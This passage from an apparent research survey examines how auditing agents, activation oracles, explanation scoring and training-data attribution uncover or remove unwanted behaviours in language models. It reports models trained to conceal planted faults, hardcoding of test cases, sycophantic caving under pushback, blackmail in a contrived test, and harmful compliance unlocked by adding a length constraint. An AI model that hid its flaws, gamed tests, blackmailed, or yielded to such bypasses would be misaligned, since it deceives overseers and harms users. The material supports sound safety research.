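| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| User sampling with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Text completion with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

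Chat alone reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. User sampling, in which the target writes user messages, helped most with the model that favours Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that chat alone rarely exposed. The target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

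The success rates depend heavily on how the researchers trained the target models. Text completion with varied prompts reached 86.6 percent on document-trained models with the simpler concealment training, probably because a model trained on 40,000 reports about its own flaw tends to produce more of them when it continues raw text. A natural fault rarely comes with documents describing it. On conversation-trained models with KTO, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Allowing ten guesses also makes the agent look better than it is, because even a successful run can leave nine wrong answers for somebody to rule out.

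### Tools that read the target's internals

Five of the tools used the target's activations. They included sparse autoencoder features, two kinds of steering and an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It is typically a LoRA fine-tune of the target itself, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains. Given activations $H$ and a question $q$, such as what the model is thinking about, it generates an answer $y$ from the distribution

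$$O(y \mid q, H).$$

On document-trained models with the simpler concealment training, these five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and with KTO they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The tools helped much more in some individual cases. With chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with the activation oracle. But it found the bias in 15 runs with prefilling and in 15 using text completion with varied prompts, neither of which requires access to the model's internals.

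Activation oracles are unreliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that they hallucinate and give vague answers. Oracles are also hard to test, because an oracle may recover the original text from the activations and answer from that, as any reader of the text could. Improvements to their training made them more convenient to use but only marginally more capable. In a small trial in *Activation Oracles* (2025), a model's description of a film contained three errors. An oracle flagged three statements in it as doubtful, and two of those were errors. Asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

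An oracle's confidence is not a reliable guide to its accuracy either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that the direction for expressed confidence in a model's activations is almost unrelated to the direction for correctness, and reports the same problem in steered oracles. An oracle can also fail to describe a concept that is present in the activations, so the lack of a useful answer does not show that the information is missing.

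### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often use their tools badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs where they had text completion, they never called it. With prefilling, they often made the target begin its reply with words it would probably have used anyway. Having another model write many varied prompts solves much of this problem, which helps explain the higher success rates in the table.

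A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

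The third difficulty is forming the right hypothesis from the evidence. For the model that hardcoded test cases, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code but never tested for hardcoding. For the model that became peppier, the Petri summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy, a more familiar fault. The agent surely knew the name of the correct answer in both cases. A cause without a name would presumably be even easier to mistake for a familiar one.

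For causes that no human can name, the main limit of AuditBench is that it measures how well an agent searches among things people can already describe. Each of its 14 behaviours fits in a line of plain English, and an agent succeeds only if one of its guesses matches that line. An agent that found a behaviour nobody has a description for could not score, because there would be nothing to match its guess against.

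Agents in similar tests also had some idea in advance of what to look for. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), agents knew to look for a hidden preference and succeeded only if their report named the right one, such as a preference for owls or for Fanta. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave its agents a description of the behaviour from the start.

AuditBench also tests whether an agent can identify what the target does, not what in its weights or training data causes it. The researchers already knew the cause because they had planted it. If a fault arose naturally, a developer whose agent guessed the behaviour correctly would still have to find the cause, just as OpenAI still had to find the reward behind the goblins after noticing them.

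Some models may have little hidden behaviour for an agent to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are built on Qwen3-14B. Only seven both showed their documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and showed it clearly more often than the original model. The success rates above come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model did.

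### Scoring an explanation that nobody has read

An autoencoder with millions of features produces more labels than people could check, so researchers usually have a language model score them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the methods. In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the feature will be on each token of a text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. When OpenAI introduced this method in 2023, only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had labels that scored 0.8 or more. Other methods have a model judge whether a passage or its marked tokens fit the label, or steer with the feature and check whether the output changes as the label suggests. Feldhus and Kopf note that a high score may reflect the scoring model's skill at spotting patterns instead of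 a good label.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows that it is possible to earn a high score without using the label at all. Chen studied a test called fuzzing on Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations of features. The scoring model sees a label and a set of passages with some tokens marked, and says for each passage whether the marked tokens fit the label. In passages where the feature is active, the marks are on the tokens that activate it most. In the others, software chooses which tokens to mark. The score is the balanced accuracy,

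$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{inactive}]\big),$$

so guessing gives 0.5.

The software marked more tokens in the inactive passages (3.6 on average) than in the active ones (1.9). Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and the text. It answers "no" if a passage has the number of marks that the software gives inactive passages, and "yes" otherwise. In one run, every inactive passage had two marks and every active passage had one, so the rule got all 25 right. On 500 features of GPT-2 small, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the labels reached 0.838. This rule works only if the number of marks in the inactive passages is known. In a test Chen had fixed in advance, a version that uses only the marks in each run scored 0.902 on another 500 features, while the language models scored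 0.844.

We can learn little about a label from a score of 0.838 if a rule that doesn't use the label can score 0.969. The language models were not necessarily counting marks, since the accuracy of one of them changed by only 0.001 when Chen evened out the marks. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of autoencoders are wrong.

Chen proposes a stricter standard. Let $S$ be the best score that any rule in a chosen set can get without the explanation. A score counts as evidence for an explanation $e$ only if

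$$\mathrm{score}(e) > S \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{score}(\tilde{e}) \le S,$$

where $\tilde{e}$ is a shuffled explanation, which belongs to a different feature. Chen recommends reporting $S$ next to every score, and two changes to the test items: cutting the passages at random points and marking inactive passages in the same way as active ones. Simulation scores should also show how much comes from ranking tokens within a passage, since merely knowing which passages are active can earn a good score. On passages cut at random, a commercial scoring model called Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A scoring model can therefore make real use of a label.

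The random networks of Heap and colleagues had already cast doubt on such scores, but Chen's rule shows a different flaw, in how the test is constructed. Tests of whole agents have flaws too. Researchers often check whether an agent can reproduce a published expert analysis, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that the agent may simply remember the analysis, and that the analysis itself may be incomplete or subjective.

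### Predicting the effect of a change

A more direct test of an explanation is whether it helps predict what the target will do when something changes. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an agent called CHIVE to create such tests from behaviour that nobody planted. CHIVE samples 30 answers to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. Each investigation costs one to two dollars.

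In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing this function:

`randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

The call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. It returned with other names that suggested a range. Gemma's answers apparently depended on the names instead of the arithmetic.

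The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. A claim was true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this with and without a tool for reading Gemma's internals. The value of the tool's output $e$ is then

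$$\text{uplift}(e) = \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{conversation} + e) - \mathrm{AUROC}(\text{conversation}).$$

Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (which describe an activation in free-form text). None of them helped. The uplift on Gemma was between −0.012 and +0.004 at every setting they tried, and never clearly different from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google did no better with the tools. The tools' outputs changed the predictor's answers, but the improvements and the mistakes cancelled out.

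The tools usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not that one led to the other. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the connection only 0.6 percent of the time. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this explains why such tools do better on planted faults. Fine-tuning a model to keep a secret word makes the word appear in its activations even though it is not in the prompt, so it stands out. In the randomNum case, the words "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, so reporting them adds no information.

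Asking the target model to explain itself is not a reliable alternative. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on explanations of their own behaviour. The models' explanations then helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Models trained to predict their own behaviour were no better at it than a different model trained on the same data.

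Their results apply to causes that people can state. To build the test, the researchers removed claims whose mechanism was too vague, as well as behaviour that changed for no apparent reason, such as when a slight rewording changed a story character's name from Sarah to Anna. Some of these removed cases may be the best natural candidates for behaviour whose cause no one can name. Stronger target models yielded fewer usable claims, because less of their unexpected behaviour had a concrete cause. The tools did not help on the unfiltered claims either.

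CHIVE finds the part of a prompt that triggers a behaviour, but not the part of the model responsible for it. Renaming the parameters corrects one answer, but Gemma will make the same mistake the next time somebody uses the names `max` and `min`. Correcting the model would require changing its weights or activations, and CHIVE does not identify which ones to change.

### Explanations that only an agent can use

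If an explanation is judged by how well it predicts behaviour, a person does not have to understand it. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an article in AI Frontiers, argues that a model whose weights take up terabytes probably cannot be explained in a paragraph. If it could, a much simpler model would probably do the same job. An agent could work with a far longer explanation, perhaps a list of thousands of weak interactions that no person could keep in mind. The explanation might even use words in ways that mean nothing to people, such as "lack", which Gemma learned to associate with short answers.

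Some evidence supports handing the search for causes to AI agents. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) develops predictive models for AI agents to read, and reports that the models that agents found easier to interpret also led to better results on later tasks. It is unclear whether people would find the same models easy to interpret. The tasks also had measurable outcomes, so a misleading explanation would have led to a visibly bad result. Someone looking for an unknown fault often has no such measure.

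Suppose an agent writes 200 pages about the interactions behind an unwanted behaviour. Nobody has to read them to test whether they help a predictor. If they raise its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.90, while 200 pages about some other behaviour leave it at 0.75, the agent's pages must contain information about how the target model responds to the kind of change in the test, even if no person can follow them.

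The result would not show that the document identifies the cause. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits in the same small network could reproduce its behaviour, and that several interpretations could fit the same circuit. Barez and colleagues describe how this happened with networks that learn group operations, a type of algebra. One team described the algorithm, a second argued that the description was incomplete and offered another, and a third found that both had missed something. A document can also predict well while containing false statements. For this reason, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) tests predictions made from an explanation alone and separately checks the explanation's claims against the source text.

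Success at predicting the effects of prompt edits would not justify a different kind of change either. If the agent recommended ablating 40 features based on its 200 pages, a developer would still have to test the ablated model, and the same applies to any other fix an agent designs. Predicting the effect of a prompt edit is also of little use in itself, since anyone can try the edit. Karvonen and colleagues see their test as a stand-in for harder questions that no prompt edit can settle, such as whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour. There is little reason to trust a tool on those questions if it fails the test, but passing would not guarantee that it can answer them.

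### Who checks the agent

An agent that misunderstands one feature may misunderstand thousands in the same way. Barez and colleagues warn that people tend to trust a report that looks thorough, and that errors may reinforce themselves if developers use an agent's findings to train the models that do the next analysis. They propose that experts review a random sample of explanations, such as 5 percent, without knowing which ones the automatic checks flagged. Developers should also compare explanations from different models, and test the agent on features with known answers, including some built to fool it.

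Expert review works only if the experts can follow the explanation. If the agent's explanation is a 200-page document they can't follow, they could still check the agent's predictions and its record on known cases, but known cases are ones that somebody was able to describe. A second agent could read the document, but it might share the first agent's blind spots, especially if the two had similar training.

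People can still judge the consequences. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes keeping a person in charge of interventions and predicting the side effects of each one. Before an ablation, a developer could have the agent record how it expects the model's scores on a range of tasks to change, then measure the scores afterwards. A wrong prediction would be a good reason to reject the change. A correct one would give some reassurance, but only about the side effects that were measured.

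## Tracing the behaviour to training data and removing it

Developers can also leave a model's internals alone and change what it learns from. If they can find the training examples that taught a behaviour, they can remove those examples and train again without knowing what in them did the harm. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its data because it knew which words to look for. Training data attribution, which means estimating which training examples produced a given behaviour, is an option when nobody knows what to search for. The usual procedure has five steps:

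1. Measure how often the model shows the behaviour.
2. Score every training example by how much it seems to have contributed.
3. Remove the highest-scoring examples, or change their labels.
4. Retrain from the same starting point and measure again.
5. Retrain once more without a random sample of the same size, and compare.

The random sample matters because training a model on less data may weaken any behaviour. A scoring method's contribution is only the reduction beyond what removing a random sample achieves.

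### Matching a behaviour to preference pairs

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe a fast way to score training examples. They tested it on OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and several intermediate versions. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, an accepted answer and a rejected answer. Training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

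DPO had an odd, unintended side effect. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95 percent of the time if the user added "(no more than 50 words)". It also complied with other harmful requests that included a constraint on length, tone or format.

To trace this behaviour, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which the earlier version refused and the later one complied. They ran both answers through the earlier version and averaged the activations over each answer. If $a(p, r)$ is the average for answer $r$ to prompt $p$, the behaviour vector is

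$$b = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ a(p_i, r_i^{\text{after}}) - a(p_i, r_i^{\text{before}}) \right].$$

Each preference pair also gets a vector, which is the accepted answer's average minus the rejected answer's. The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$d_j = a(p_j, r_j^{+}) - a(p_j, r_j^{-}), \qquad \mathrm{score}_j = \frac{b \cdot d_j}{\|b\|\,\|d_j\|}.$$

Suppose there are only two activations and two test prompts, whose differences are $(2, 5)$ and $(4, 3)$. The behaviour vector is their average, $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Four preference pairs might then score as follows:

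| Pair | Accepted minus rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| B | (0, 2) | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| C | (8, −6) | 0/50 = 0 |
| D | (−4, −3) | −24/25 = −0.96 |

A filter would remove A first and then B. It would keep C, whose vector is the longest but points in an unrelated direction. Removing A stops it from pushing the model towards the behaviour. Swapping A's accepted and rejected answers reverses its vector to $(-4, -3)$, so A then pushes the model away from the behaviour.

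Xiao and Aranguri scored all 378,000 pairs in this way. Retraining without the top 30,000 cut the rate of harmful answers by 63 percent, compared with retraining on all the data. Swapping the labels of those 30,000 pairs instead cut it by 78 percent but slightly reduced mathematical ability. Twenty language models had written the answers. Dropping every pair that involved the four models most linked to the harmful behaviour cut the rate by 84 percent.

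With 30,000 pairs removed, the method beat both a gradient-based method and a language model that rated the toxicity of each answer, but it did worse than both when the smallest number was removed. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the behaviour vector, $320 with the gradient-based method and $500 with the language model.

The method requires examples of the behaviour but no description of its cause. Here, though, the cause was easy to describe once somebody read the top-ranked pairs, which typically had a harmful prompt, an accepted answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the method would find a cause people couldn't recognise.

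The researchers also looked for behaviours that nobody had specified. They computed a vector for each of many ordinary test prompts, compared it with the vector for each preference pair, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of scores. One group linked new compliance with harmful requests to pairs that rewarded it. Other groups reflected changes in formatting and wordier greetings. Goodfire does not claim that this grouping alone would have rediscovered the behaviour with the added constraint.

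### Where filtering did no better than random removal

Another group of researchers tried to remove habits that OLMo 3 7B, a later model in the same family, shows after supervised fine-tuning. In this stage a model learns to imitate example answers. The habits included telling distressed users that their feelings are valid, presenting both sides of a question, using bold text and refusing requests.

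To make repeated training practical, the researchers used LoRA and about 25,000 examples, 1 percent of the full dataset. They wrote 100 test questions for each behaviour and scored every training example with four kinds of method: influence functions, a probe, a method based on activation differences like Goodfire's, and a language model that read each example. For the habit of validating feelings, the language model looked for anything that might indirectly encourage that habit, such as deference or a reluctance to disagree. The researchers removed the highest-scoring 10 percent of examples, then tried 25 percent.

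For most behaviours, this was generally no more effective than removing the same number of examples at random. Refusal was the main exception.

The methods did work on a simpler problem. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations and trained a model on them, which produced emergent misalignment. They then removed half of the data and retrained:

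| How they chose what to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The failure on ordinary habits therefore needs another explanation. One clue is that many of the habits appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems. By contrast, refusal returned when they added the examples with the highest refusal scores to the coding data.

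The researchers suspect that many of these habits belong to an assistant persona the model has already learned, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-like data brings it out. OLMo 3 is trained on a lot of this data before supervised fine-tuning begins.

The researchers stripped the bold markers from training examples and found that the model used bold as often as before, but this result is doubtful. One reader reported that in a quick replication, removing bold from the right examples did reduce its use of bold. Before fine-tuning, the model also used bold in 69 percent of that reader's tests, compared with the 29 percent originally reported, perhaps because the questions were different.

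Another reader compared the findings to experiments in which a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, survived the removal of every suspicious example. This reader thought the features responsible were spread across the text in ways nobody could interpret. One of the researchers disagreed and suspected that each remaining text slightly favoured Catholicism in a way an expert could spot. If so, a human could name the cause, and the filter was just not sensitive enough to catch it.

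### How redundancy defeats a filter

A filter can fail even if it ranks examples sensibly, because several parts of the data may each be enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose a dataset contains three groups of examples, each pushing the model towards the behaviour with a strength of 1, and the behaviour appears if the total push is at least 1. Removing two groups leaves a push of 1, so the behaviour remains. Swapping the labels in those two groups instead changes each of their pushes to −1, which brings the total to −1 and stops the behaviour.

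| Change to the data | Total push | Does the habit appear? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| Remove A | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| Remove A and B | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| Remove all three | 0 | No |
| Swap A | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | Yes |
| Swap A and B | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 | No |

Removing any one group alone changes nothing, so a score based on that effect would be zero for all three groups, even though together they are the whole cause. A better score would give each group a third of the credit, but a developer who removed only one or two groups would still see no improvement. Swapping works before all three groups have been changed because the altered groups counteract the one that remains.

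Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a real model. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, the resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits did not persist when the researchers used the original answers to the same prompts.

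The researchers then changed only the 734 prompts where either Gemini's answer or the original one mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with the originals removed the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to roleplay. Google DeepMind suggests that related behaviour elsewhere in the data has the same effect when the obvious examples are gone. Attribution usually estimates the effect of removing a little data, so it works well for behaviours that depend on a few examples and badly for those that any large enough subset of the data can produce.

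Finding those prompts required someone to guess that dates and roleplay mattered, which is possible only when a person can name the suspected cause. Replacing every answer with one from a different model requires no such guess, but it also changes everything else the student would have learned from the original writer.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The most informative comparison applies Goodfire's method to a different behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often OLMo 3 7B gives up a correct answer under pressure. The researchers took 1,000 factual questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed back in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The model gave in 12 percent of the time before preference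 training and 32 percent after it. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 training pairs, chosen by cosine score, did not fix this.

Filtering failed for sycophantic agreement, even though that behaviour came from preference training. This rules out the possibility that filtering works for preference training, which Goodfire studied, but not for supervised fine-tuning, which the study of OLMo 3's habits examined.

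Perhaps filtering fails when the model learned the behaviour before the stage whose data was filtered, which fits many of OLMo 3's habits. When researchers cut off an answer just before a habit appeared and had the earlier version of the model continue it, that version often showed the same habit. But the test also suggested that the model learned to validate feelings during supervised fine-tuning, and filtering failed on that habit too. Sycophantic agreement also rose during the stage whose data the researchers filtered.

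It also seems to matter whether the data contains plain examples of the behaviour. The successes involved compliance with harmful requests, refusals and bad financial advice, which are all easy to see. Blank and colleagues found only 11 examples in which a user corrected the model on a fact, and none showed sycophantic agreement. When only one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the accepted answer just 10.6 percent of the time, so the data appeared to discourage sycophancy. However, plain examples are not enough for a filter to work. The data that made Gemini doubt the date contained such examples, and removing them achieved little.

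The best explanation is that the data left after filtering is still enough to teach the behaviour. Blank and colleagues trained models on random samples from half of the preference data. The rate of sycophantic agreement was 14.3 percent with 10,000 pairs, 27.3 percent with 50,000 and 31.1 percent with 75,000. The last figure is about the same as the official model's rate. A filter that removes 60,000 of 260,000 pairs leaves 200,000, far more than the 75,000 in the largest of these samples.

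This isn't conclusive on its own, because a random sample contains about the same share of any especially harmful examples as the full dataset. The experiment with only coding problems is a stronger test of redundancy because it leaves out whole categories of data. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had similarly found that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept.

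For sycophantic agreement, the source of the redundancy is fairly clear. In the half of the data that had the stronger effect, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every accepted answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The large model gives in to pressure about 22 times as often as the small one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on answers from different pairs of writers. If $s_C$ is the rate of giving in for the model that wrote the accepted answers and $s_R$ the rate for the other, then

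$$\ln \frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

predicted the trained model's rate well ($R^2 = 0.76$). Each pair seems to carry a little of the difference between its two writers, whatever the pair is about.

Swapping all the labels in this half of the data reduced the rate to 0.6 percent, lower than before preference training. But it also taught the model to imitate the weaker writer. Its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge fell from 56.3 percent before preference training to 39.3 percent, partly because many of its responses no longer contained a readable answer.

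A more practical correction is to take the accepted and rejected answers from models that give in at similar rates, or from many models. Training only on the half of the data written by a variety of models produced a model that gave in 21.1 percent of the time. A developer can make this change without identifying any harmful examples, but has to know which behaviour to measure in the models that write the answers.

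### When the model writes its own training data

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it learns from, so removing one answer changes the model that writes all the later ones. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested whether attribution can find the answers responsible for a behaviour in this setting. A short round of fine-tuning first gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a habit of replying "QZXBT" to the invented word "frobnitz". Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, about half of the answers were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT".

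In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, retraining without the answers that had earned a bonus lowered the rate of the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen answers had no effect, so the answers that earned a bonus were a cause of the habit.

The attribution methods did not consistently outperform a control that ranked training steps by the size of the gradient, without regard to the habit. Between 38 and 42 percent of the answers the methods ranked highest had earned a bonus, compared with about 9 percent expected by chance. The control scored between 39 and 42 percent, and it matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs.

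The reason lies in the training method, which is called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If all four answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one answer earns a bonus of 8 and the others earn nothing, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58, and the weights change. Large gradients therefore identify the steps where the rewards differed, and the planted bonus created many of those steps. Among the early steps with non-zero gradients, every method performed at about chance.

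Nautiyal then scored individual answers. The trained model also gave the highest probabilities to answers with the planted word, so a method could do well just by favouring probable answers. After a correction for this, GAS, the only attribution method tested this way, had AUROCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs, while gradient size alone had 0.73, 0.52 and 0.74. When the second model generated new answers, the AUROC for GAS fell from 0.62 to 0.53, so a single experiment could have made GAS look either informative or little better than chance.

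The gradient for the planted word alone, without the rest of the answer, did point in the expected direction in all three runs. This might help when a behaviour is confined to a few words, but a developer has to know which words.

These results come from one small model and one artificial habit. Nautiyal concentrated the habit in a short period of training so that there would be something to find. A behaviour spread across all of training, as sycophantic agreement is in OLMo 3's preference data, would probably be harder to trace.

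### Searching the data by concept

Some methods help the search along by starting from a concept, which brings labels back. An influence function usually measures a training example's effect on one particular answer, so it may favour examples that merely share words or topics with that answer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, measure the effect on a direction $v$ in the model's activations instead:

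$$I_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \big( v \cdot a(x) \big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z).$$

Here $a(x)$ denotes the model's activation on a test input, $\theta$ the weights, and $\ell(z)$ the loss on training example $z$. In one test, a misaligned model recommended a black-market weapon to a user who wanted revenge, and its answer mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to features about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", traced it to features about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

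The full calculation is slow, but the researchers show that two simpler scores approximate it. One is $v \cdot [a(x, y) - a(x, y')]$, where $y$ is the training answer and $y'$ is the answer the model would have written. The other is $v \cdot a(x, y)$. On 1,000 examples, these scores took 142 and 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 for Concept Influence. Goodfire's method resembles the first score, but it uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own and derives the direction from observed behaviour instead of a chosen concept.

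Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets in which half of the examples were harmful. Concept Influence was the best guide to which examples to remove in all four datasets. The simpler scores did well when the harmful examples resembled the test questions, but the simplest one sometimes failed completely on mathematical solutions with mistakes. These datasets are more like the planted financial advice than like OLMo 3's ordinary habits, because a clearly separate half of the data caused the behaviour.

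The researchers also trained a model on ordinary conversations written by people. Training on all of them raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that the simplest scoring method rated safest gave the same 67 for instructions and 0.8 for evil. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from training on less data, since that score generally rose with the amount of data.

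A training example can match a concept linked to a behaviour without causing the behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features linked to emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Filtering out the stories might therefore remove a lot of harmless fiction and leave the behaviour unchanged. Testing this requires retraining the model without them.

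Developers can also search for problems before they train. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) presents a tool for this, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the details. They run a sparse autoencoder on both answers in every preference pair, group features that tend to be active together, and sort the pairs into clusters by subject. For each cluster $B$ and group of features, they calculate

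$$\Delta = \text{mean of } u_i \text{ inside } B \;-\; \text{mean of } u_i \text{ outside } B,$$

where $u_i$ is positive if the features appear more in the accepted answer to prompt $i$ and negative if they appear more in the rejected one. Suppose $u$ for refusal features averages −0.4 among requests framed as fiction and 0.1 elsewhere. Then $\Delta = -0.5$, which suggests that training will make the model less likely to refuse when a user calls the request fiction. A language model describes each cluster, and a person browses the results.

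For Llama 3.1 8B trained on OLMo 3's preference data, these predictions closely matched the changes in feature activity after training ($R^2 = 0.9$). A version for particular kinds of prompt was less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$). Both figures measure changes in feature activity on prompts from the same dataset, so they do not show how well the tool predicts changes that a user would notice.

The tool found problems that few people would think to test for. Some training pairs rewarded answers that went along with harmful requests once the user had set them in a fictional world. Others rewarded vivid stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. After training, the model also invented web links on sensitive topics and flattered users who asked nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire could get the model to refuse the harmful requests again by changing the data or the training,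 but it only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery.

In a test with planted traits, Bhalla and colleagues found that removing individual tokens from the training data worked less reliably for broad traits, such as overconfidence, than for a habit of mentioning goblins. This again suggests that filtering works best when a few identifiable pieces of data cause the behaviour.

The tool can also miss a diffuse cause. Goodfire expected this preference data to increase sycophancy in general, but its tests showed little change apart from the flattery about physics. Blank and colleagues found that training OLMo 3 on the same data more than doubled sycophantic agreement. The two groups trained different models and measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. If no pair in the data shows a model giving in to pressure, there may be no cluster that a person could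 recognise as the cause.

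## Blocking an unlabelled direction during fine-tuning

Filtering fails when almost every training example carries a little of the unwanted behaviour, because the remaining examples still teach it. A developer can instead keep all the examples and limit what the model learns from them. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues developed a method for this called GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), which needs no description of the unwanted behaviour. It fine-tunes a model once normally, finds the largest single change in each weight matrix, and then fine-tunes the original model again with that change blocked. The method helps only if the largest change is the unwanted one.

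### How a trait becomes tied to a task

The reasoning behind GRASP starts with how people make datasets. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe the insecure code data as generated from instructions to include hidden, subtle vulnerabilities, as if written by a malicious programmer. These instructions, $C$, cause both the task $T$ (writing vulnerable code) and the trait $S$ (the malicious persona) in every example. The two need not occur together elsewhere, but this dataset has no examples of one without the other, so the model learns both.

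The trait then spreads to other subjects. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as a mixture over the personas $p$ that it might adopt:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x).$$

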